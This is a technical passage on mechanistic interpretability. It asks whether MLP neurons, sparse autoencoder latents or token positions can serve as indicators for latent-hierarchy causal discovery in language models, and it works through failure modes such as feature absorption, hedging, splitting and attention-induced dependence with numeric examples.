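The same nonlinearity can make linear rank tests give the wrong number of latent variables, so an analyst working with MLP neurons needs a nonlinear theorem. Suppose one standard Gaussian latent variable z has four indicators, two equal to ReLU(z) plus noise and two equal to ReLU(−z) plus noise. All four are pure children. If we split them into two groups with one indicator of each kind, the covariance between the groups is 0.34 for indicators of the same kind and −0.16 for indicators of different kinds. The determinant of this 2×2 cross-covariance matrix is about 0.09 rather than zero, so a linear test gives a count of two latent variables instead of one.

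In Arora and colleagues' second experiment, the number of indicators per concept was more encouraging. They asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires it to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. From 257 neurons with high importance scores, they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups of two to six neurons, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state".

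Each of the six groups has at least two neurons, enough to provide the two indicators that the theorems require if the group reflects one latent variable. The neurons' descriptions make that doubtful. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. A neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". These neurons help the model answer this question, but each seems to respond to something broader than its group's label, or different from it.

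Neurons in different layers also fail the requirement that observed variables be leaves, since an earlier neuron can affect a later one. For example, the two "Texas" neurons are in layers 6 and 21. Neurons in the same layer cannot affect each other directly, but only three of the six groups, "state", "say a capital" and "say Austin", contain two neurons from the same layer.

Restricting the analysis to a single layer solves that problem, but the neurons still don't each have their own noise. In the smallest GPT-2 model, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, which all compute their activations at each token from the same 768 numbers. By the chain-rule argument, they cannot have 3,072 independent sources of noise. If one neuron responds to something besides the concept of interest, others are likely to respond to it too, and a rank test will count that shared input as another latent variable.

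## Can sparse autoencoder latents serve as indicators?

Kong and colleagues' theorem offers an argument for using SAE latents as indicators. When they move up a level, they replace indicators on their working list with the estimated parents, so a latent variable recovered in one round can serve as an observed variable in a later one.

The later rounds do not depend on how the analyst obtained these variables. If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had already recovered the lowest level of a hierarchy of features, the analyst could start those rounds with the SAE's latents, without dividing up the residual stream. A latent may measure its feature's strength on the wrong scale, because the theorem identifies variables only up to an invertible transformation, but it must not mix in information from other features.

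The working list must also meet two conditions. First, no variable on it may cause another. In one of Kong and colleagues' examples, a latent variable z₂ has three measured children and a latent child, z₄. The first round finds both z₂ and z₄, but z₂'s measured children stay on the list in its place until z₄ has been added. A sparse autoencoder doesn't follow such an order, so it can put "animal" and "cat" in one flat list even though "animal" is a parent of "cat" and therefore not a leaf.

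Second, the list must carry all the information about the latent variables still to be found, which is doubtful for SAE latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. A standard SAE with an average of 40 latents active per token explained 72% of the variance. An analyst could add the unexplained 28% as one more block, but that block would probably depend on many features at once.

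### Where an SAE latent's own noise could come from

All the SAE latents at a token position are deterministic functions of the same residual stream vector, so any noise specific to one latent must already be in that vector.

If the SAE has recovered the features correctly, the text can supply this noise. Knowing that "animal" is active doesn't determine which animal the text mentions, and this uncertainty is the noise specific to "cat". A few thousand coordinates cannot carry 65,536 independent continuous noise terms, but if only about 40 latents are active on a token, only about 40 strengths have to vary at once.

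The same sparsity also makes it difficult to apply Kong and colleagues' theorem, which is about continuous variables and differentiable functions. With 40 of 65,536 latents active per token, the average SAE latent is exactly zero on 99.94% of tokens. Kong and colleagues mention earlier theorems for discrete variables. An analyst could apply one of those to the on/off pattern and ignore how strongly each latent fires.

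Reconstruction error is a more troublesome source of noise because SAE latents share it. Each latent is computed from the residual stream vector's component along its own encoder direction. If the part of the vector that the SAE fails to represent is spread evenly over all directions, the errors it causes in two latents before the nonlinearity have a correlation equal to the cosine of the angle between their encoder directions. A rank test would count this shared error as another latent variable.

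Some SAEs also make their latents depend on one another by design. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so an SAE latent can be off because others were larger. Suppose 50 SAE latents would all be positive on a certain kind of token, with strengths drawn independently from the same distribution, and k is 40. Exactly 40 are then on for each such token. Because this total is fixed, the on/off values of any two have a correlation of −1/49, or about −0.02. With 100,000 such tokens the standard error is about 0.003, so the analyst would detect a dependence that comes entirely from the selection rule.

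An analyst can avoid this selection effect by using a ReLU SAE, which switches each latent on or off based only on that latent's own pre-activation. The BatchTopK design that Bussmann and colleagues used selects the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens during training, but applies a fixed threshold afterwards. Recording activations with the fixed threshold also avoids the effect.

### Siblings that exclude each other

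Even an SAE that recovered every feature perfectly could fail to provide pure children, because concepts under the same heading often exclude one another.

Suppose an "animal" latent is active on 20% of tokens, and on each of those tokens either "cat" or "dog" is active, but never both. If the two are equally common, each is active on 10% of all tokens. Pure children of one parent must be independent once the parent's value is known. If "cat" and "dog" met this condition, they would be active together on a quarter of the animal tokens, or 5% of all tokens, and their covariance would be 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.1 = +0.04. But since they are never active together, their covariance is 0 − 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.01.

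Adding more species would not help, because two SAE latents that are never active together have a covariance of minus the product of their activation rates, however many siblings they have.

To see what a rank test makes of this, add two better-behaved SAE latents, A and B. Each is active on half of the animal tokens, independently of everything else, and never on other tokens. A linear test is valid here because the parent is either on or off. Any indicator's average then takes only two values, and a straight line fits two points exactly. The covariances between {cat, A} and {dog, B} are:

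| | dog | B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| A | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The determinant is −0.002, and it would be zero if "cat" and "dog" were independent given "animal". Between {cat, dog} and {A, B}, all four covariances are 0.04 and the determinant is zero. One split has rank 1 and two have rank 2, which is the pattern of a two-level hierarchy, so the analyst would place "cat" and "dog" under one new latent variable and A and B under another. The signs of the covariances rule out a linear model of that shape, but a test that uses only the rank would miss this.

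Larger groups of mutually exclusive SAE latents are even more misleading. If four of them fire at rates p₁ to p₄, the covariance of each pair is −pᵢpⱼ. The determinant for {1, 2} against {3, 4} is then p₁p₃p₂p₄ − p₁p₄p₂p₃ = 0, and the other two splits also give zero. A token is only one word at a time, so any four SAE latents that respond to four different words pass the tetrad conditions for pure children of a single cause, even if the words are as unrelated as "cat", "parliament", "seven" and "although".

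An analyst can catch this error by checking the sign of the product of the three covariances among any three indicators. In a real one-factor model, this product is a square, so it can't be negative, but here it is −(p₁p₂p₃)². For SAE latents that are each active on one token in a thousand, however, the correlations are only about −0.001, and the analyst would need around ten million tokens to distinguish them from zero.

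Merging "cat" and "dog" into one variable with three states (neither, cat, dog) fixes the violation, because the parts of a single observed variable may depend on each other in any way. But "animal" then has only one indicator, and the theorems require two. The analyst also has to know which SAE latents to merge, which is part of what the analysis was supposed to discover. Because "cat" excludes "parliament" as well as "dog", merging consistently would combine all the SAE latents for single words into one very large variable that records which word the token is.

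A more general SAE latent could be a second indicator. If the SAE had an "animal" latent that was active on every animal token, it would measure the parent without noise. However, standard training tends to damage general latents like this one.

### General SAE latents with gaps

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "feature absorption" for the problem where a general SAE latent stays off on some tokens where it should be active, and a more specific latent supplies the general feature's direction instead.

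Their proof shows why training favours this. Let f₁ and f₂ be orthogonal unit vectors, where f₁ represents a parent feature and f₂ represents a child feature that appears only when the parent does. The first SAE latent reads along f₁ − δf₂ and writes f₁, while the second reads along f₂ and writes f₂ + δf₁. Here δ ranges from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption).

On tokens with only the parent feature, the first SAE latent has activation 1 and the second is off. On tokens with both features, their activations are 1 − δ and 1, so the output is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the sum of the activations on these tokens falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. A training loss that penalises activity is therefore lowest at full absorption (δ = 1).

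Suppose "animal" is active on 20% of tokens, "cat" is active on a quarter of those, and most other animals have no SAE latent of their own. If the "cat" latent also encodes "animal", the "animal" latent can stay off on cat tokens. With a penalty of 1 per active latent, this lowers the expected penalty from the two latents from 0.25 to 0.20 per token without reducing reconstruction accuracy.

The effect on the inferred graph is much larger. Without absorption, the covariance between the "animal" and "cat" SAE latents is 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.05 = +0.04. With full absorption, they are never active together and the covariance is −0.0075. The covariance is zero when δ is about 0.84, and an analyst would then conclude the two concepts are unrelated. The "animal" SAE latent is also no longer a pure child of the "animal" feature, because "cat" switches it off.

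The proof compares only weights of this form, but trained SAEs behave as it predicts. Chanin and colleagues placed four artificial features in a fifty-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) appeared only together with another (the parent), the parent's SAE latent switched off whenever the child was present. The SAE latents for the two unrelated features were unaffected.

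Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy isn't strict. In another run, the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, and the parent's SAE latent still fell from a strength of 1 to 0.67 when both features were present. A batch TopK SAE, which has no explicit penalty on the size of activations, also showed absorption.

One test for absorption in real SAEs used Gemma-2-2B and a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. The test also used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the first letter from the residual stream. In one SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it did not activate on the token "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, was active instead.

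Latent 1085 is only about a fifth as aligned with the probe's direction as 6510, but it was about five times as strong on this token, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the stream. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. When the experimenters removed the probe's direction from 1085 first, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that 1085, the word's latent, was carrying the information that the word starts with S.

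They then looked for such cases across hundreds of SAEs. They counted a case as absorption if the probe identifies the letter, every first-letter latent is off, and a single other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, dominates the model's answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. The count misses partial absorption and cases with several absorbing latents, so the true rate is probably higher. It also can't cover layers after the seventeenth, because by then attention has moved information about the letter to another token position.

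Bussmann and colleagues report a similar case with word meanings, which are a less unusual kind of concept than first letters. They trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model of children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the closest matching latent did not activate on many occurrences of "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents.

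Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption could even help find hierarchies. It leaves an asymmetry in the weights, in which the parent's encoder direction contains a negative amount of the child and the child's decoder direction contains a positive amount of the parent. An analyst could search for such pairs directly, without a rank test. They caution that the asymmetry may have other causes. A method that infers links from weights would also need its own justification, since the latent hierarchy theorems concern the distribution of observed variables.

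### Splitting, composition and hedging

Sometimes a general SAE latent disappears through feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a larger dictionary (an SAE's full set of latents) replace one latent from a smaller dictionary. For instance, a latent for punctuation marks may become separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for upper-case and lower-case L in an SAE with about 16,000 latents.

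Splitting is often acceptable for interpreting a model, because each narrow SAE latent is still easy to understand, but in causal discovery it produces the cat-and-dog problem. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as the covering of a broad set of inputs by narrower sets that almost don't overlap. SAE latents that activate on such sets have negative covariances, whereas two indicators of one cause should have a positive covariance.

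A strong enough penalty on activity can also have the reverse effect and merge siblings. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives the penalty above which one shared direction gives a lower loss than separate SAE latents for the children. The paper calls this absorption too, although nothing has to switch off. Suppose k children are active together and each differs from the shared direction by an amount α. Separate latents add kλ to the loss, where λ is the penalty per latent, and the shared one adds λ plus a reconstruction error of kα². The two are equal when λ = α²k/(k − 1). In simulations, this formula predicted the transition to within 15% in all 30 settings.

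When siblings exclude each other, k is 1 and the threshold is infinite, so no penalty is high enough to merge them. Siblings can merge only if they appear together, and these are the only ones that could have been independent given their parent. At a high penalty, the SAE would therefore lose the suitable indicators and keep the mutually exclusive siblings, which are unsuitable.

Sparsity also encourages SAEs to learn latents for combinations of features. If a text often mentions red triangles, an SAE can represent them more sparsely with one latent for "red triangle" than with separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Bussmann and colleagues call this feature composition. The combined latent has two parents even if colour and shape are independent, so it is not a pure child of either. Chanin and colleagues cite an analysis of SAE decoder directions that broke an "Einstein" latent into parts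 such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

Making the dictionary smaller reduces splitting and absorption but causes a different kind of mixing. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, the latent for one picks up part of the other. This happens because squared reconstruction error is smaller when the SAE reconstructs both features imperfectly than when it reconstructs one perfectly and ignores the other.

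They demonstrated this with an SAE that had one latent and two features to represent. When the features were independent, the latent represented only the first. When the second feature appeared only with the first, and in a fifth of the cases where the first appeared, the latent's direction contained about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. When the features were negatively correlated, the direction contained a negative amount of the second. A high sparsity penalty made no difference in these two cases of mixing, but it removed the mixing when the features had a mild positive correlation.

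Hedging is a particular problem for causal discovery because it affects only correlated features, which are the only ones a rank test can use. The effect grows with the amount of mixing. In the six-indicator example from the previous section, mixing a tenth of z₂ into x₁ moved a determinant from zero to −0.075, and mixing in a quarter moves it to −0.19.

To measure hedging in real language models, they added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training it on 250 million tokens. They gave an unextended copy of the SAE the same extra training. If the old latents had contained parts of features that the new ones now represent, the old latents' directions should shift along the new ones by more than chance. This happened at every width tested on Gemma-2-2B, from 128 to 65,536 latents, although the shift was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below. In one trial, they added a single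 latent, which responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to the HTML attribute that links to style sheets and other files.

Widening the SAE increases absorption and narrowing it increases hedging, so no dictionary size avoids both problems. The measure of hedging doesn't translate into a mixing fraction, so it isn't clear how much hedging remains at large widths.

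### Do two sparse autoencoders produce the same list?

A latent hierarchy theorem takes the list of observed variables as given, so it matters whether retraining the SAE would produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia 160M (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). Both used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights.

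They paired each SAE latent in one dictionary with a partner in the other to maximize the average similarity. They called a pair shared if the encoder and decoder directions gave the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. Only 42% of the SAE latents were shared. For a pair of SAEs with 131,000 latents on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The similarities fell into a high cluster and a low one, so the results don't depend much on the exact cutoff.

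If 42% of SAE latents recur and a latent variable needs two of them as indicators, both would recur in only about 18% of cases, assuming they recur independently.

Training more SAEs produces counterparts for only some of the unmatched latents. Across nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and that description scored as accurate in an automated test.

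ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier work had found that more than 90% of SAE latents recurred in smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2. Agreement fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. Most of these experiments used MLP outputs. Paulo and Belrose found even less agreement for the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small model, but not in Pythia.

Changing the dictionary size also changes the list of latents. Bussmann and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues found that when an SAE doubles in size, only a third of the larger one's latents represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts similar to those in the smaller SAE, but more sparsely. The larger dictionary therefore does more than add entries to the smaller one, so a graph over one doesn't carry over to the other.

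The features themselves may still be well-defined. Uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries guarantee that, under suitable conditions, the data determine one set of features, but training may still settle on another. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) presents its negative result as evidence about what SAEs find in practice, not about what is possible in principle. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to a training objective with many local optima.

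Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more hopeful account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated the probability that a similar version of each SAE latent would reappear in an independent run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones individually mattered little and mostly responded to rare surface patterns, but they came from low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across runs. Different runs divided the same subspace in different ways.

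An analyst could then keep only the stable SAE latents. Dropping indicators is harmless as long as every latent variable still has enough pure children, although it makes information conservation harder to satisfy. The analyst could also treat each recurring subspace as a block. The axes inside a block don't matter, so it wouldn't matter how a particular run had divided the subspace. But each block counts as only one indicator, and a recurring subspace may itself have several parents.

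### SAEs that train for a hierarchy

Several newer designs are meant to keep general and specific concepts in the same dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. In Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment, the first 2,048 SAE latents had to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on through five levels to all 65,536. In the first-level reconstruction, a specific latent from a later level can't fill a gap left by a general one, so the gap increases the training loss.

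They compared this design with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active SAE latents per token:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| SAE latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

This is a large improvement for a small loss of accuracy, though training takes about 50% longer. But the first levels are in effect narrow SAEs, which are prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues show that Matryoshka training reduces absorption while increasing hedging. Since absorption subtracts the child from the parent's encoder direction and hedging adds it, they tried weighting the levels differently so that the two errors would cancel. This worked almost perfectly with four artificial features. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each level three quarters of the weight of the next larger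 one improved most of the scores, but they don't expect one set of weights to suit every feature.

Matryoshka training doesn't solve the instability problem. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the method doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

Using SAE latents as indicators does not remove the sibling problem either. A reliable "animal" SAE latent and a three-state variable for "cat" and "dog" would give the "animal" feature its two indicators, but an analyst who already has that latent does not need a theorem to discover the feature. The theorem would be useful one level up, for a concept such as "living thing" that has no SAE latent. The indicators for that concept would be "animal" and "plant", which also mostly exclude each other.

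The levels are also a product of the training method. The experimenters chose the number of levels and their sizes, and the first 2,048 SAE latents would have to reconstruct as much as they could by themselves even if the data had no hierarchy. The links between levels are better evidence. The objective doesn't require the SAE latent for "Lily" to be active only when the one for female words is, so if this holds throughout a large text, it probably reflects the language model or the text.

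Other designs also train the links between latents. According to *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), earlier methods looked for parents and children in finished dictionaries by checking whether one SAE latent was active only when another was. This check fails under absorption, because the parent is off exactly when the child is on. Tree SAE applies an activation condition during training and adds a reconstruction condition intended to tie parent and child more closely. Cao and colleagues report that it learns hierarchical pairs significantly better than existing SAEs and remains competitive on standard benchmarks.

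A Tree SAE may be useful to an analyst who wants a readable map of related concepts. It is less suitable as input to a latent hierarchy theorem than a flat dictionary of specific SAE latents, because the parents in the tree are observed variables that are not leaves, and the dependence between parent and child is partly an effect of the training conditions. One could measure this effect by training a Tree SAE on artificial activations with the same feature frequencies but no hierarchy, then counting the parent–child pairs in the resulting tree.

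## Can token positions serve as separate views?

A transformer keeps one residual stream vector for each token position, so its activations are already divided by position. Treating each position's vector as an observed variable doesn't require choosing axes or training a second network. Kong and colleagues' theorem allows observed variables to be vectors.

Positions in the same document also share causes. If a document is a French recipe, its language and topic affect the vectors at nearly all of its positions, so both look like latent variables with many children. Each position also has its own cause, the word at that position. Researchers call blocks that share a latent variable in this way "views". A 100-token document would supply 100 views, enough for up to 99 latent variables by the counting argument in the section on coordinates.

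Each document is one sample in this analysis, so "position 5" has to be the same variable in every document, even though it may hold a verb in one and a comma in the next. The analyst can treat the choice of word as noise specific to that position. But then the analysis can recover only latent variables that affect several positions at once, such as topic, language or writing style. Token positions are therefore poorly suited to finding a hierarchy like "animal" above "cat" when both concepts describe a single token.

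### How attention links the positions

Attention breaks two requirements for pure children: independence given their parent, and no effects on one another.

The first attention layer adds a weighted average of information from positions 1 to 5 to the vector at position 5, and one from positions 1 to 9 to the vector at position 9. The first five tokens therefore influence both vectors. If the third word is an unexpected "volcano", both vectors shift together, even among documents with the same topic. The next attention layer can also add information from the vector at position 5, which already contains information from earlier tokens, to position 9.

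Attention can also copy content forward. If position 5 holds the name "Lily", a later layer can write that name into the vector at position 9 to help predict the next word. In a graph with one node per position, this is an arrow from position 5 to position 9, so position 5 is not a leaf. Measuring every position at the same layer avoids that arrow, because vectors at one layer don't affect each other, but the vectors at earlier layers then become hidden common causes of the measured vectors.

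A small example shows how this can make a rank test give the wrong result. Suppose each document has one latent variable z, its topic, with variance 1. Token t contributes eₜ = z + εₜ, where the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Before attention, every position is a pure child of z.

Now let one attention layer add to each position the plain average of e₁ to eₜ. The topic enters every position twice, which contributes 4 to every covariance. For two positions s and t, with s earlier, the noise contributes another 2/t. Half of this arises because the average at t includes εₛ, and half because the two averages overlap. The covariance is therefore 4 + 2/t, where t is the later position. Between positions {2, 5} and {4, 10} this gives:

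| | Position 4 | Position 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Position 2 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Position 5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

The determinant is 0.42, so the rank is 2. Splitting the positions into {2, 10} and {4, 5} also gives a determinant of size 0.42, but the split into {2, 4} and {5, 10} gives zero. As with "cat" and "dog", these ranks suggest a two-level hierarchy, with positions 2 and 4 under one latent variable and positions 5 and 10 under another, although the documents have only one latent variable, their topic.

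For any four positions, the test likewise pairs the two earliest with each other and the two latest with each other. Together, these pairings fit a ladder-shaped tree with a new latent variable at almost every position. A real hierarchy of that shape could produce the same covariances, so with Gaussian data no test could reveal the mistake. The sign check that detects mutually exclusive SAE latents doesn't help either, because all the covariances are positive.

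In this example, the shared noise becomes negligible late in a document, adding only 0.004 to a covariance of 4 at position 500. But real attention often concentrates on a few earlier tokens instead of averaging evenly, so two positions can depend strongly on the same word even late in a document.

### The embedding layer

Before the first attention layer, positions share no inputs. In GPT-2, the residual stream at this point is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. The position vector is the same in every document, so it doesn't affect covariances, and all the variation at a position comes from its token.

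This removes the dependence that the model adds, but the model hasn't computed anything yet. The vectors come from a lookup table with one entry for each of about 50,000 tokens, so an analyst would in effect be studying the text in a different encoding.

Even among documents on one topic, tokens depend on each other. For example, "New" at position 5 makes "York" at position 6 more likely. If a language model wrote the text, the model used the earlier token as one of its inputs when choosing the later one.

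### How much do vectors depend on earlier positions?

The dependence between positions is large in trained models. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on text from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books and code. With a context of 500 tokens, a weighted sum of the vectors at preceding positions explained up to 80% of the variance in the vector at the next position.

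Any 500 vectors would explain some of the variance. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 coordinates, so 500 random directions would capture 22% of variance that was spread evenly over all directions, and real activations are less evenly spread. The 80% also combines the effect of shared topics, which a causal analysis needs, with the effect of copied words, which it has to exclude. So the figure is good evidence that positions are far from separate, but it doesn't measure how badly they violate the independence condition.

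Lubana and colleagues also found that the dependence changes along the document. The similarity between a vector and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier differed noticeably across positions. The effective number of directions in which vectors varied rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each document.

The theorems allow every observed variable to have its own function, so differences between the functions at different token positions violate no condition. They do reduce the number of samples, because an analyst can't pool positions 5 and 400 as repeated measurements of one variable. A million-token corpus of thousand-token documents would supply a thousand samples, one per document.

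The proposed remedy is a new kind of autoencoder that splits each vector into a part predictable from earlier positions and a new part. The model assumes that the new parts are independent across positions, which resembles the separate noise that the theorems require for each observed variable. But a topic that persists through a document is predictable from context, so it would largely end up in the predictable part. If the new parts were independent, the covariance between them at any two positions would be zero, and a rank test on them would find no latent variables.

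The predictable parts are more relevant to a hierarchy. In stories written by GPT-5, they were much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events, and smaller blocks of similar tokens sat inside larger ones. This nesting reflects how a story divides into episodes. But Lubana and colleagues found it by clustering similar vectors, and no recovery theorem shows that such clusters correspond to latent causes.

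### A model with links between positions

Instead of requiring positions to be independent, an analyst can include the links between them in the causal model. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, take this approach. Their model has two equations:

xₜ = Azₜ

zₜ = B₁zₜ₋₁ + B₂zₜ₋₂ + … + Mzₜ + εₜ

The observed variable xₜ is the whole activation vector at position t, and zₜ contains the latent variables at that position. The matrix A mixes these into xₜ. The B matrices contain delayed links from latent variables at earlier positions, and M contains links between those at the same position. The links in M cannot form cycles, and every latent variable has independent noise. In a court judgment, a delayed link might run from a latent variable for "appeals" to a later one for "affirmed".

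The recovery result doesn't need pure children, but it makes three other assumptions.

1. Smooth, positive density: every combination of values of the latent variables at neighbouring positions must be possible, and the probability density must vary smoothly. Two concepts that exclude each other violate this assumption, and so does a concept whose strength is exactly zero on most tokens.

2. Sufficient variability: changes in earlier latent variables must alter the distribution of later ones in enough different ways. Merely shifting the mean of a Gaussian distribution is not enough.

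3. Sparse links: here, two latent variables count as neighbours if they remain dependent once all the others are known. No latent variable may have a neighbour that is also a neighbour of all its other neighbours.

The theorem's third assumption excludes the simplest kind of pure child in a hierarchy. If "cat" has "animal" as its only neighbour, "animal" automatically fits the description that the assumption forbids, because "cat" has no other neighbours to check. The assumption can still hold if "cat" has further links, for example if it tends to stay active from one token to the next.

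Under these assumptions, a model that uses the fewest links needed to reproduce the distribution of the activations recovers each latent variable up to order and scale. It can also recover the direction of the links if linked latent variables at the same position have different parents at earlier positions. The main proof covers links from the preceding position only, and an appendix describes the extension to longer delays.

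Every latent variable in this model affects the activations directly, because otherwise A would not be invertible. The model can therefore include "animal" if the activations represent it. Unlike a latent hierarchy theorem, however, it can't be used to identify a higher-level cause that acts only through other latent variables.

### Tests on simulated data and Pythia

In simulations with up to 1,024 dimensions, Song and colleagues recovered latent variables whose mean correlation with the true ones was about 0.9. An earlier nonlinear method, IDOL, ran out of memory above 200 dimensions. The simulated noise followed a Laplace distribution, whose density has a sharp peak at zero, so the data didn't meet the smoothness assumption. The method still worked, which suggests that this assumption is stronger than necessary in the linear case.

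They then trained the model on activations from Pythia-160m, using 50 million tokens from the Pile and delays of up to 20 tokens. For each pair of features, they kept the largest coefficient over the 20 delays.

To check the links, they chose three kinds of text with an obvious sequence. In the legal texts, "APPEALS" comes near the beginning and "AFFIRMED" near the end. The XML files and emails had similar opening and closing markers. For each kind, they picked the pair of features that responded most to the sequence and divided its coefficient by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. For comparison, they trained ordinary sparse autoencoders and used regression to estimate the delayed links between their latents.

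| | Legal | XML | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE and regression | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Song and colleagues | 19.95 | 8.63 | 2.66 |

Part of this gap could come from how the score works. Their training penalises nonzero links, which pushes most coefficients towards zero and shrinks the standard deviation. If one coefficient in a thousand equals 1 and the rest are zero, each nonzero coefficient scores about 32, whether or not it describes a real link. They mention no such penalty for the baseline regression. The scores are still some evidence, because a random pair from such a matrix would almost always score zero. An appendix gives the comparison as 20.02 against 2.39 and doesn't explain why these figures differ from the table.

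The number of features is a bigger problem. The theorem assumes that the activations determine the latent variables, so A must be invertible. Pythia-160m's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so a model with 768 features fits this assumption. But the main examples use 3,072 features, partly because training was less stable with 768.

In a footnote, Song and colleagues defend the larger number by pointing out that sparse features can be recovered from fewer measurements. Such recovery requires most features to be exactly zero at any given position, but the theorem's first assumption requires a positive density for every combination of values. A set of 3,072 features can't satisfy both requirements, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the examples.

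The features also seem to mix meanings. In one list of delayed links, many are plausible, such as one from nationality adjectives to the nouns that follow them. But feature 1856 appears once as a technical error message and once as the volume number in a case citation. A feature with two unrelated meanings isn't a single latent variable up to scale.

Attention is also more flexible than the B matrices. Each coefficient in those matrices applies at a fixed distance and has the same value throughout a document, whereas attention selects tokens by content and can copy a name from 4 tokens back in one sentence and 60 in another. An analyst who keeps the largest coefficient over 20 delays can see links of different lengths, but the linear model still can't represent which of them operates in a particular sentence. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may miss nonlinear interactions.

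### How many neighbouring positions does a hierarchy need?

*Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains a theorem about latent variables on several levels. In weather records, for example, a seasonal level might influence a monthly level, which influences a daily level. Each level also depends on its own previous state. Only the lowest level directly affects the measurements, which may be noisy.

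By the theorem, 2L + 1 adjacent observations are enough to recover L levels. For a two-level hierarchy over text, those observations are the vectors at five neighbouring positions, the current one and two on each side.

The number comes from an argument that treats the past, present and future observations as three views. These views must be independent of each other given zₜ, the present state of all the levels. In the model, each level has as many dimensions as one observation, so the past and future views each need L observations to match the size of zₜ.

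The argument is easiest to follow when zₜ has finitely many states. For a fixed present observation x, let Mₓ be the matrix of joint probabilities of x with each possible future and past. Independence given zₜ implies that Mₓ = FDₓR, where F contains the probability of each future given each state, Dₓ is diagonal, with the probability of x given each state, and R contains the joint probability of each state and past.

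Summing Mₓ over all present observations x gives M = FR. If F and R are invertible, then MₓM⁻¹ = FDₓF⁻¹. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the columns of F, which describe the future each hidden state leads to, and the eigenvalues are the probabilities of x in each state. An analyst can compute MₓM⁻¹ from the data alone and so recover the hidden states. The probabilities of at least some present observations must also differ between states, or the eigenvalues would coincide.

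Li and colleagues prove a continuous version, which first recovers zₜ as one block. Under further assumptions, they separate its levels and then the individual latent variables. The first step doesn't require the present observation to determine zₜ, so the theorem avoids the information conservation problem that affects single coordinates.

The independence assumption fits text poorly. Attention can copy information directly from the residual stream at position t − 1 to position t + 1. If it copies a name, past and future remain dependent given zₜ unless zₜ includes the name.

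The assumption also fails at the embedding layer. In the theorem's model, the noise in one observation has no later effects, but in a text the choice of a word affects what follows. Suppose zₜ indicates that the name of an American city starts at position t, and the noise determines whether the word there is "New" or "Los". The next word is then likely to be "York" or "Angeles" accordingly, so the two observations are dependent even given zₜ.

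An analyst could add the word itself to zₜ, along with any earlier word that might still matter. In the extreme case, zₜ is the entire text so far. The independence condition then holds trivially, but the analyst would only recover the text they started with. The theorem also requires the few observations on each side to reflect every difference in zₜ, which is harder when zₜ is larger.

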